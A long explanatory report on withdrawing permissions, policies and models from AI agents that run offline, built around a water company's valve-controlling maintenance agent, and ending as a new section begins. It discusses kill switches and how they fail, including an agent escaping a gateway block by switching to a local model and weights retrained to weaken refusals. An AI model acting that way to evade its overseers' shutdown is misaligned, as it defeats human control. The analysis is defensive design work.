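Suppose head office ends the epoch at one o'clock during the storm. The supplier installs its fence within a minute and sends its receipts. The station doesn't answer, so the verdict stays indeterminate until the station provides evidence. Head office can truthfully report that the supplier now refuses the agent and that a revocation is waiting for the station, but not that the agent has stopped.

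This is the valve controller's problem in reverse, because head office can't tell whether the station still has work under way. Zhu and Wang point out that two remote systems may look identical from outside even though only one still has an action waiting.

Confusing "sent" with "stopped" could endanger people at the station. If a manager treats the revocation as complete once head office has sent it, a repair crew might start work on a pipe while the agent can still open the valve above them. If the verdict is indeterminate, the manager knows to have someone lock the valve by hand first. Zhu and Wang leave such measures to each company's policy, as long as nobody relabels the result as a success.

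Expiry can reduce the uncertainty, because head office knows, to within the clock error, when the controller must have stopped accepting the token. But the agent may have opened the valve before then, or left a scheduled job that the controller will run without checking the token again. Head office needs the station's records to find out whether the agent did either.

A "stopped" verdict covers only the services on the company's list, so a queue left off that list could still cause a late purchase. The verdict also doesn't undo earlier actions. If the supplier accepted the pump order before the fence, the company has to cancel the order separately or pay for it.

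### When revocation goes too far

Head office might try to prevent late actions by shutting down every agent below the maintenance agent. But the stores department would then lose the supplier's ordering agent, which it also has a right to use. Stopping a parent agent's heartbeats can cause the same problem.

Leaving the ordering agent completely alone causes the opposite problem. It might still complete the maintenance department's purchase, despite the revocation, by counting it as work for stores.

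Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording which combinations of authorisations would be enough for each job, and which one the job is using. If maintenance or stores could each authorise the purchase alone, the job can continue under stores' authorisation, but it has to switch explicitly. The system makes a new decision under stores' current epoch, keeps the purchase details unchanged and issues a receipt. If the purchase needs both departments' approval, withdrawing either approval ends the job. The test suite included one case of each kind. The prototype let the first job continue after the switch, and it refused an attempt to proceed with the second on only one approval.

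The Coalition for Secure AI's rule that revocation should cascade is compatible with this if companies apply it to individual delegations rather than whole agents. Revoking the maintenance department's delegation to the ordering agent would then leave the stores department's delegation in place. For this to work, every job has to carry a record of the authorisation it depends on. If the supplier can see only that the ordering agent is ordering a pump, it can't tell which department's work the order belongs to.

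The switch also needs a connection, because someone has to confirm that stores' authorisation is still current. If the supplier installs the fence and then loses contact with the water company, it will refuse the purchase until they reconnect, even if stores would have approved it.

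## How can new policy be delivered safely to agents that are often offline?

The water company may need to change its agents' permissions without revoking their credentials. Suppose the station's policy lets an agent open the valve while the reservoir is above three metres, and in a dry summer head office raises the limit to four. Every token stays valid, and only the valve controller's copy of the policy has to change.

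A revocation only takes access away, and if it never arrives, the token's expiry eventually has the same effect. A policy update can remove permissions, add them or do both, and it applies to every agent at the station. If an update never arrives and head office gave the old policy no expiry date, the controller could go on applying the three-metre limit for years.

### The steps of a sound update

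Suppose the controller holds policy 12 and head office has just written policy 13. A sound update takes six steps:

1. Head office puts the new rules, the station's name, the version number and an expiry date into one file and signs all of it.
2. The controller checks the signature with a key it already holds, so whoever carried the file can't have altered it.
3. The controller checks that the version number is higher than 12. A valid signature can't rule out an old policy, because head office signed policy 11 too.
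4. The controller compares the expiry date with its clock.
5. The controller saves the policy and then records the number 13 in memory that can't return to a lower value, such as a monotonic counter. Otherwise a thief could restore an old copy of the controller's storage, and the controller would accept policy 12 again.
6. The controller sends head office a signed receipt that names the version it now applies.

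The order within step 5 matters if the power fails halfway. If the controller has saved policy 13 but its recorded number is still 12, it can raise the number when it restarts. If it had raised the number first, it would restart with policy 12, reject it as too old and have no policy.

### How The Update Framework divides the signing

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for protecting software updates. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. The framework does not interpret the contents of the files it delivers, so it can deliver a policy as easily as a program.

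It splits the signing between four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys to trust for every role | Senior managers, with keys in a safe |
| Targets | The size and fingerprint of each approved file | The engineers who approve policies |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | The person who publishes a release |
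| Timestamp | The version and fingerprint of the latest snapshot | An unattended server that signs every day |

The timestamp key has to be on a connected server, where a thief is most likely to steal it, but the thief can't use it to approve a policy. The specification recommends keeping the keys for the other three roles offline. A role can also require several signatures, for example from two of three engineers, so that one stolen key isn't enough.

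The controller starts from a root file that the company installed on it before sending it to the station. It looks for newer root files, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files and finally the policy, checking each against what it has already verified. If it holds root file 3 and the latest is file 6, it fetches 4, 5 and 6 in order. Each must carry signatures from enough of the keys listed in the file before it. The controller ignores the expiry dates of files 4 and 5 and checks only that of file 6. A station that has been cut off for a year can therefore catch up with every change of keys.

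### Replayed and frozen versions

In a rollback attack, someone delivers an old version of a policy in place of the current one. A thief with the tablet might offer the controller policy 11, which allowed the valve to open at two metres. The signature is valid, but the controller refuses the policy because it has already accepted one with a higher number. The snapshot file prevents the thief from combining the new policy for the valve with an old one for ordering parts.

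Programmers can get this check wrong. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in the framework's version for the Go programming language, which checked for rollback incorrectly in every role except root. An attacker could use this flaw to make devices install older software.

In a freeze attack, the thief keeps the controller on its current version by delivering the same files again and again. No version number falls and every signature is valid, so only the expiry date of the timestamp file exposes the attack. Head office's server signs a new timestamp file every day, even if no policy has changed, and each file might be valid for two days. If the thief holds back the new files, the controller detects within two days that it is no longer getting current information. The Update Framework's *Security* states that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

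Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures heartbeats and describes them as by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address such a narrow threat. That criticism is fair for an office computer, since an attacker would have to control its connection for a long time. The threat is much broader at the pumping station, where the person who carries the updates may be the thief. Using heartbeats there requires somebody to bring a fresh file every two days.

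The controller can still treat an expired file's version number as the minimum for the next file. VMware describes a test in which a client with an expired timestamp file successfully fetches newer versions.

Version numbers that can only rise allow a fast-forward attack, in which someone with stolen keys signs a file with a very high version number. Once the controller accepts that file, it treats head office's genuine policy 14 as a rollback. To recover under the framework, head office uses the root role to replace the stolen keys. When the controller finds that the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which contain the false version numbers.

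A monotonic counter would block this repair because it can't be lowered. The company could avoid the problem by putting a count of key changes in the leading digits of the recorded number. Under the third set of keys, policy 13 would count as 3,000,013, and a thief could raise the number only to 3,999,999. After head office changed the keys, policy 14 would count as 4,000,014, and the controller would accept it.

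None of this can get new policy to a device that receives nothing. An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, so The Update Framework requires only that the device detect the problem. When the timestamp file expires, the controller can detect that its rules may be out of date, but it can't determine whether they are, what the new limit is, or whether a thief or a storm blocked the updates. The framework leaves the response up to each application.

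### Two sources and a receipt

Uptane applies the same roles to the many small computers in a vehicle. According to its standard, vehicles can be offline for long periods and so miss updates, including key changes.

A vehicle using Uptane's full checks installs software only if two separate sources agree. The Image repository, which people control and change fairly rarely, holds the approved software. The Director is an automated service that decides which software each vehicle should install. At the water company, the Image repository would hold every approved policy and the Director would assign policies to stations. An intruder who took over the Director could then assign only policies that the engineers had approved. A release counter on each policy would stop the intruder from going back to an older one.

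One computer in the vehicle, the Primary, downloads updates and passes them to the others. The Primary has to make every check, but the standard lets weaker computers check only the Director's file. A computer that checks only that file has no protection against someone who controls the Primary and has also stolen the Director's keys. The tablet is the pumping station's equivalent of the Primary, and a thief may well be holding it, so the valve controller should make every check itself.

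The files can be delivered without a network. In one of Uptane's examples, a fault in a keyless entry device locks people out of their cars, and the manufacturer sends owners and dealers the correction on USB sticks. A technician can likewise bring a signed policy to an offline agent on a tablet.

Each computer in the vehicle signs a version report that serves as a receipt. The report contains the fingerprint of the installed software, any attack the computer has detected, the latest time it can verify, and a number that changes with every update cycle so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The computer produces a report even if an update fails. At the station, the report has to come from the valve controller, because a receipt from the tablet wouldn't show that the controller was enforcing the new policy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, receivers confirmed revocations that the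 gateways behind them never enforced. Until the controller's report arrives, head office has to assume that the station may still be using policy 12.

### What a stale policy can do

The most obvious harm is that the controller applies a permission that head office has withdrawn. With the reservoir at three and a half metres, a controller using policy 12 would let the agent open the valve, which policy 13 does not allow.

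A stale policy can also block an action that head office has since allowed. Suppose a flood is coming, and head office issues a policy that lets agents open a relief valve without a technician's approval. A controller that hasn't received the new policy will still block the agent. An expiry date doesn't help and may make things worse, because a controller whose policy has expired will probably allow less than before.

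The third harm comes from applying old rules to new data. In *Zanzibar* (2019), Pang, Cáceres and colleagues describe the system that Google uses to decide who may see what in services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. It keeps copies of more than two trillion access lists in tens of data centres. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a check uses the list from before Bob's removal, Bob can read what Charlie added. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. A short delay in hiding the old text would matter less, because Bob could already have read it.

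The order of changes matters too. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, and Charlie then moves documents into the folder, where they inherit that list. A system that applies these two changes in the wrong order could show Bob the documents.

Zanzibar could prevent this by consulting the very latest lists for every check, but that would be slow and would fail whenever a distant data centre was unreachable. Instead, when Charlie saves the text, the document service asks Zanzibar for a "zookie", an encoded timestamp, and stores it with the text. When Bob later tries to read the document, the service sends the zookie back, and Zanzibar must use access lists that satisfy

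*T*(lists) ≥ *T*(text).

Alice removed Bob before Charlie added the text, so any lists at least as recent as the text also include Bob's removal. For most checks a nearby copy is recent enough, and Zanzibar answers more than 95% of them within ten milliseconds (Pang et al.).

The same idea would work at a station with no connection. Head office could mark each new file with the lowest policy version that may govern it. Suppose policy 13 bars the maintenance agent from reading door codes, and a file with new codes arrives marked "13". A controller that still holds policy 12 would compare the two numbers offline and refuse to open the file. Head office could mark new tokens too, so that a controller receiving one could detect that its policy is out of date. But the controller would still handle old tokens and old data under policy 12.

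### A route that the revoked agent doesn't control

Ho, Leung and colleagues, in *Smart Locks* (2016), examined five home locks that people open with their phones. Four had no internet connection and received all their updates through users' phones. When an owner revoked someone's access to one of these, the Danalock, the manufacturer's server sent the revocation only to that person's phone, so the person could keep access by switching the phone to flight mode. The server didn't send the revocation through other people's phones, even when they used the lock later, but the owner's app reported that the revocation had succeeded.

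The fifth lock, Lockitron, had its own Wi-Fi connection, and every request needed the server's approval. A revoked user couldn't block this check, but a server or Wi-Fi failure could lock everyone out. Ho and colleagues recommend a design without a direct connection, in which the lock's copy of the rules may be out of date for a while before it updates.

Some permissions may never reach the server. According to Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2022), some locks, such as the Kwikset Aura, don't share certain entry codes with the manufacturer's servers. This protects those codes from an intruder on the servers, but presumably also prevents the servers from revoking them.

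Revocations and new policies need at least one route that the revoked party doesn't control. For example, a water company could put the latest files on every technician's tablet, so that the next honest technician to visit an offline station delivers them to its controller. Signatures and rising version numbers make it safe for the controller to accept the files from anyone. The station remains exposed until that technician arrives, but a second channel, such as a satellite link, would shorten the wait.

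### When a bad update arrives quickly

If a channel reaches every device within seconds, a faulty update can break them all that quickly. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon regularly receives small files about new attack techniques, which the company stresses are configuration data, not code. In that respect they are similar to a policy. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file that made Windows computers crash. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected devices. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, among other organisations.

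CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February. A definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the tests and the earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input. The July file was the first to require a particular value. The program that checks files before release was also written to expect 21 inputs, so it approved the file. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the missing value, and because it was running in the core of Windows, the error stopped the whole machine.

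Computers that were offline for those 78 minutes were unaffected. Some computers that crashed couldn't stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online.

Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025, in the system that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May, Google had added code for new quota checks. The code crashed if a policy had blank fields, but Google didn't notice during the region-by-region rollout because the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. The first such change came at about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, and it had blank fields.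 Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds, and the checking system crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had applied the new code's off switch everywhere within 40 minutes. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because all the restarting programs contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. The whole incident lasted three hours, according to Google's preliminary statement, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). Google promised to make its programs wait for random and increasing intervals before trying again. The water company's controllers should do the same, because many stations may reconnect at the same moment after a storm.

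Google also promised to make the checks fail open. That is sensible for quotas, where a fault usually lets some customers briefly use more than their share, but it would be a poor rule for the valve.

Both companies had released their program code in stages but sent the data that triggered the fault everywhere at once. The water company could make the same mistake by testing new controller software for weeks and then sending every station an untested policy. The damage can also be physical. Techdirt's *'Smart' Lock Vendor Locks Hundreds Out Of Their Home* describes how a bad update from the manufacturer LockState disabled hundreds of door locks.

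Because version numbers can only rise, a corrected policy also needs a higher number than the faulty one. If policy 13 is faulty, head office must restore the rules of policy 12 by signing them again as policy 14. Similarly, CrowdStrike's corrected file took effect because it had a later timestamp than the faulty one.

### Slow changes and fast removals

CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, waiting before each step to check for crashes and other faults. Suppose the water company has 200 stations. It sends a policy to two of them and waits an hour, sends it to 18 more and waits four hours, then sends it to another 60 and waits a day. The last 120 stations get the policy 29 hours after the first two. That delay is probably acceptable for an adjustment to the reservoir limit, but if the update revokes a stolen tablet's access, it lengthens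 the exposure window at those 120 stations by 29 hours.

A staged rollout also reveals less when stations are often offline. If a test station sends no report, head office can't tell whether the new policy crashed the controller or a storm cut the line. So the first group should be stations with dependable connections, and only a signed report from the controller should count as a success. But these stations may differ from the remote ones, so the test could miss a fault that appears only after a long disconnection.

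Updates that only remove permissions have a good claim to a faster path. If *A* is the set of actions that the controller allows and *D* is the set that head office wants to remove, the controller will afterwards allow

*A* \ *D* ⊆ *A*,

which means everything in *A* except what is in *D*. Whatever *D* contains, the result can't include a new permission. Someone who stole the key for signing removals could lock agents out, but couldn't use it to open a valve. The company could therefore keep that key on a connected server, ready at any hour, and leave the engineers' keys offline. A plain list of revoked tokens and agents also has a simple, fixed format, so the company can test in advance how the controller handles it.

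The update has to remove permissions, and deleting a line of the policy can add one instead. Deleting "never open the valve during repairs", for example, would let agents open the valve during repairs.

Removing permissions can still cause outages, as happened when HP mistakenly revoked its own Mac printer software. If the controller's software took a blank entry to mean "every agent", an entry left blank by mistake could stop all 200 stations within seconds. A removal can even be dangerous, for example if an agent has just opened the valve and loses permission to close it. The company could exempt the permission to close the valve from fast removals and require a second person to sign any fast removal that affects more than a few agents.

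Even an urgent removal could go to two well-connected stations five minutes before the rest. In both the CrowdStrike and Google failures, the crashes began very soon after the data arrived, so a test that short would probably have revealed them. The delay would leave the other stations exposed for only five more minutes, although the test would miss faults that take longer to appear.

A remote controller also needs a way to recover if it crashes and can't download a correction. It could keep a copy of policy 12 and return to it if policy 13 won't run, as Uptane recommends backing up working software before an update. But this is a rollback, and a thief who could make policy 13 fail would regain every permission that policy 13 had withdrawn. Keeping the list of removed agents in a separate file limits the damage, because the controller can return to the older rules and still refuse every agent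 on the list.

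## What can be withdrawn from a model that runs on someone else's device?

Revocation lists and policy updates act on the components that check an agent's requests. If the model runs on the agent's own device, someone may also want to withdraw the model, perhaps because it has a dangerous fault that nobody noticed before release. The tablet at the pumping station holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so with suitable software it can run the model without contacting anyone.

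The developer who trained the model, the water company that owns the tablet, and whoever is holding the tablet each have some control over that copy. The table lists four things that the developer or the company might try to withdraw.

| What to withdraw | Who can enforce it | Does it work while the device is offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to outside services | The service or controller that checks the agent's credential | Yes, if the verifier has received the revocation or the credential has expired |
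| Future updates | The developer or the maker of the operating system | Yes, but the installed version keeps working |
| The key that decrypts the model | A key server and a protected component on the device | Only if the device hasn't stored the key, or deletes it on a schedule |
| The ability to run the model | The operating system, management software, the chip or a person at the machine | Only through limits already on the device, or by hand |

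Refusing access to services restricts the agent without changing the model. For example, the agent can't order a pump once the supplier refuses its token. Withholding updates achieves the least, because the tablet keeps the version it has. It also means the tablet misses any corrections to the model's faults. Whether anyone can do more depends mostly on how the model got onto the device.

### Models that the operating system manages

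Google keeps fairly close control of Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on phones and in the Chrome browser. Android apps don't need their own copy of it. They send requests to a system service called AICore, which, according to the Android Developers Blog (2024), runs the model centrally and ensures that it runs safely. Google also uses AICore to apply safety filters and distribute new versions, so one update can replace the model for every app on the phone that uses it.

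The model can run without a connection. Google's *About Android AICore* says that features such as summaries work in airplane mode. After an update, the phone keeps the old model for up to three days so it can switch back if the new one fails. If Google replaced the old model because it was unsafe, it would still stay in storage for that long.

Chrome gives companies a stronger control. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser deletes the model if a company's policy disables the feature, and it may do so in the middle of a session without waiting for running prompts to finish. Chrome doesn't download the model again until an application requests it. But if head office sets the policy remotely, an offline computer won't receive the policy until it reconnects.

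Chrome checks for a new model each time the browser starts. Google doesn't say that a model ever stops working because it has missed updates. Chrome does delete the model if the user goes 30 days without meeting certain conditions, which can include using the model. This resembles a lease, but it mainly removes unused models. An agent that ran the model every day would meet the usage condition even if nobody wanted the agent to keep running.

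Users can also turn off the local model. Some of the browser's AI features don't use it and may continue after its removal, according to a Google support page quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*.

Since 2025, Apple's Foundation Models framework has similarly let apps use a model of about three billion parameters that comes with Apple's operating systems and works offline. Apple changes the model through system updates, so an iPhone that never updates keeps the older model. Users can turn off Apple Intelligence, the set of features the model belongs to.

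In both companies' systems, apps reach the model through the operating system, which could therefore enforce a limit. For example, it could refuse to run a model that had gone 30 days without a signed renewal. Neither company appears to do this, probably because customers value a model that works without a connection.

### Encrypted models and their keys

Developers can also put a model of their own inside an app and encrypt it. Apple added this option to Core ML, its machine-learning software, in 2020, when Katti and Durant presented it to developers. It works in five steps:

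1. The developer creates a key with Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and Apple stores it on its servers.
2. Xcode encrypts the model while it builds the app, as Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains.
3. The user installs the app with the encrypted model inside.
4. When the app first loads the model, the device fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely.
5. The device decrypts the model into memory, which avoids leaving a readable copy in storage (Packt's *Encrypting Core ML models*).

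Someone can refuse at the fourth step, but usually only once. In *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how to help users with poor connections. The accepted answer was to load the model when the user first opens the app, so that the key is already on the device when it is needed. This would help a technician about to drive to a remote station, but if Apple later stopped issuing the key, the technician's tablet would probably keep using its stored copy.

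The key server can also fail when nobody intends to withdraw anything. In July 2025, a developer reported in *ML models failed to decrypt and load* that models in a live app had stopped loading, with no change to the code, because Apple's server could find no record of the key. The fault seems to have cleared by the next day, but it reportedly affected all users of at least one app. If so, some devices must have requested the key again after already loading the model, so a stored key may be less dependable than the forum's advice suggests.

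Samsung's Knox security system checks an app's identity before letting it use an encrypted model. According to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, a service on the phone compares the app's name, version and developer key with a policy file, and gets the decryption key from a protected component only if they match. This stops other apps from using the model. It doesn't obviously help withdraw the model from an approved app, because someone who keeps the old app, model and policy file would still have a matching set.

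A stricter system checks the device before releasing the key, a process called remote attestation. The key server sends a random number to a protected chip on the device. The chip signs a report containing that number and fingerprints of the running software. The server checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with an approved list, and encrypts the model's key so that only this device's protected component can decrypt it. This lets the developer refuse devices reported stolen or running altered software.

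What happens next depends on where the device keeps the key. If the protected component stores it permanently, the developer can no longer withdraw it. If the component holds it only in memory, the device has to request it again after every restart. The tablet could then be disabled if its battery ran out during the storm, because the technician could recharge it in the van but couldn't reach the key server. The component could also make the key a lease by deleting it after a day.

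Deleting the key isn't enough if the model is already running, because the decrypted weights are in memory and an agent that is never shut down may not need the key again. The protected component would also have to erase the weights, or at least stop computing with them.

All these methods rely on the device's holder being unable to break into the protected component. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read secrets passing between a server's processor and its memory. These secrets included keys for signing attestation reports, which an attacker could use to forge a report that appears to come from an approved machine. The attack requires physical access, which someone who has stolen a device has.

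### Robots with a model on board

A robot can't always wait for a distant server before moving an arm, and it may work where there is no signal. In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs entirely on the robot and turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Developers can adapt it to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

Google DeepMind first gave the model only to trusted testers, which let it choose who received the model and any later versions. But a robot designed to work without a network can't depend on Google's approval for each movement, so withholding the next update from a tester wouldn't stop the robot the tester already has.

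Machine builders have long used emergency stop buttons, which also work when a machine is cut off from central authority. The international standard IEC 60204-1 permits two kinds. One cuts power to the motors immediately. The other brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting power, which is safer for an arm that would drop its load. A stop circuit separate from the model's software works whatever the model does and needs no network.

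Such a button would also help with the old valve motor, which obeys any command from the tablet. A switch on the motor's power supply would stop the agent from moving the valve even though no component checks the agent's permissions, and it would cost far less than a new controller. But someone has to be at the station to use it, and a thief there could switch the power back on unless the company locks the switch.

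### Weights that anyone can download

Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall them afterwards. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 and soon took it down, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copied the files, which they uploaded again elsewhere.

A developer could put an expiry date or an online check into the software that comes with the weights. This would stop only people who used that software, because the weights also work in other programs. Filters that are separate from the model have the same weakness. Training a model to refuse certain requests puts the limit into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken the refusals.

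A licence gives the developer a legal claim. For example, Meta's licence for its Llama models lets the company end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the files. This may work against a business that Meta can identify and sue, but it has no effect on the copy on a stolen tablet unless someone finds the thief.

The last reliable chance to limit a model therefore comes before its weights are published. A developer that first offers the model through its own servers can watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the weights are out, only the people and systems that the model deals with can restrict it. The supplier can still refuse an order from an agent that runs on published weights, and the valve controller can ignore its commands, because neither check depends on who made the model.

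The developer's loss of control is partly an advantage for the water company. If the company runs published weights on its own tablets, no developer or government can switch off its maintenance agent during a flood by shutting down a server. The company can also delete the model from any of its tablets that it can reach.

### Blocking the path to a cloud model

Several companies now sell "kill switches" for AI agents, though the name can overstate what the products do. The security company CrowdStrike launched one on 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the version available that day works through a gateway, a server that passes requests from a company's agents to their AI models. An administrator can set the gateway to stop passing on these requests, but the model provider continues to serve its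 other customers.

Cutting off a model at the gateway works well on an agent whose only model is in the cloud and whose requests all go through the gateway. Without the model, the agent can't plan its next step, even if its credentials remain valid. CrowdStrike describes blocking chosen models and providers, with blocking by type of agent "coming soon". Cutting off a model would therefore presumably also disable other agents that use it through the gateway.

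A model on the tablet never sends its requests to the gateway, so the block doesn't affect it, and the agent can continue at the station throughout the storm. Even with a connection, an agent that could switch from a cloud model to a local one could avoid the block by switching. For the same reason, a company that relies on a gateway has to prevent its agents from reaching a model provider by any other route.

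Stopping a local agent requires software on the device. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is such software, and CrowdStrike (2026) advertises a kill switch that uses it to end a malicious agent and keep it from running again anywhere in the organisation. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes a press release with a similar promise. But according to CrowdStrike's web page, some of the features it mentions may be unreleased, and EconoTimes lists termination on devices as planned, with no date. Customers should probably assume that they have only the gateway block until CrowdStrike confirms the rest.

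Another CrowdStrike product, Agent Access Controls, sets which agents may run on a company's computers. Such a rule could work offline if it had reached the computer before the connection failed. A new order to stop an agent, like any other revocation, would have to wait until the computer reconnected. Someone with full control of the computer might also be able to remove the sensor.

Slashdot's article also quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who calls the kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". It may prevent further actions, but it doesn't undo messages already sent or payments already started. She adds that its value depends on how quickly someone notices abnormal behaviour and which systems the product covers.

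### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers have proposed building the limit into the chip, so that it would apply even to someone who has the weights. In January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested in *Secure, Governable Chips* that advanced AI chips could include a protected module that enforces such limits. One possible limit is an operating licence that the owner must renew. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined the idea the same month in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, looking for ways to export chips without losing control over their use.

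The proposal, usually called offline licensing, would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a public key for checking licences.
2. The owner asks the licensing body, perhaps a regulator or the manufacturer, for a licence.
3. The licensing body signs a message that names the chip and gives the licence a number and an allowance, in hours or in operations.
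4. The chip checks the signature and confirms that it hasn't used that number before.
5. The chip runs until it has used up the allowance, then stops or slows down until it gets another licence.

The chip never has to connect to the internet, because the owner can load the licence from a USB stick. As with a lease, the licensing body withdraws permission by not renewing the licence, so the chip can keep working until its remaining allowance runs out.

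Later in 2024, James Petrie published a more detailed design that would add the check to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The chip would need to verify new firmware, refuse older versions and keep a record of used licences in secure memory. Based on public documents, he thought Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, already had these features, and he estimated that existing chips might support the scheme within a year.

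Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat firmware unless the hardware was changed further. He argued that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is a reasonable defence against someone training a very large model, which takes thousands of chips, but it is much weaker for a single stolen machine, because the thief has to repeat the attack on few chips, if any.

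The design would also miss most small devices. CNAS and RAND were concerned with powerful data-centre chips, but the model on the technician's tablet runs on an ordinary mobile processor. When a chip licence lapses, every program that needs the chip stops, including a valid agent that shares the machine with a revoked one.

The idea remains largely a research proposal. In August 2025, after Chinese officials had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches and should not have them. In December 2025, the company described optional software that helps data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Tracking location might help to catch smugglers, but it doesn't stop a chip from working.

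Reber's main objection was that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent weakness for attackers to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government access to users' communications and turned out to have flaws. He rejected the comparison with finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those features.

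Offline licensing partly answers this objection because the chip doesn't have to accept a shutdown command from the internet. But a thief with the licensing body's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and a fault there could halt chips around the world when their allowances ran out. Let's Encrypt's two-and-a-half-hour halt in May 2026 mattered little to sites with time left on their certificates. A longer failure at a chip licensing body would be far more serious if the affected chips ran hospitals' systems.

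How much privacy the owner loses depends on what they must reveal to get a licence. In the basic scheme, the owner gives only the chip's identity, and the licensing body can tell roughly how much the chip is used. If the licensing body also required the chip's location or a record of its work, it would learn a good deal about the owner's business.

The licence issuer's power is the hardest of these problems to design away. The issuer can shut down a competitor, a critic or another country's data centres by not renewing a licence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a partial remedy in January 2025. Large AI machines would need signatures from three international bodies every week, and each set of signatures would work on every machine, so the bodies could only pause all the machines together. This protects against favouritism, but it also means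 the scheme can't revoke one agent's permission. Any scheme that could do so would also let the licensing body cut off a customer it disliked.

### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have mostly asked for systems that somebody can stop, without requiring developers to reach every copy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, so the maintenance agent might be covered if the station's safety depends on it.

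This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover. A physical switch at the station could satisfy the requirement without any connection, because Article 14 doesn't require the developer to be able to stop the system remotely.

California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The final text limited this to training, models "controlled by a developer", and modified versions the developer controlled, so a developer that had published its weights would not have had to stop copies on other people's computers. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

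A bill before the US Congress is less explicit about copies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as requiring the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. This would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, that the company offers to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year.

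A developer that only published weights would probably fall outside this definition. But a company might both host a model and publish its weights, and the bill, unlike SB 1047, doesn't expressly limit the shutdown to copies the company controls. When it updates the definitions, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider how companies make weights available, so it could settle the question by rule. Until then, a company might face a duty that it could meet only on its own servers.

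After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown. The company would have to notify affected users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check this by audit, remote data or on-site inspection, which is sensible because a confirmation often proves only that a message arrived. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

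The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model, and that the bill's definitions cover neither internal tests nor unreleased models. In late November 2026, the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended.

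## What should an agent be allowed to do while it cannot check in, and for how long?

A shutdown order, like a revocation, has no effect at the pumping station until it arrives. Until then, the valve controller can only follow a rule that head office chose in advance. The simplest rules are to fail open, which lets the agent carry on, or to fail closed, which stops it.

### The case for carrying on

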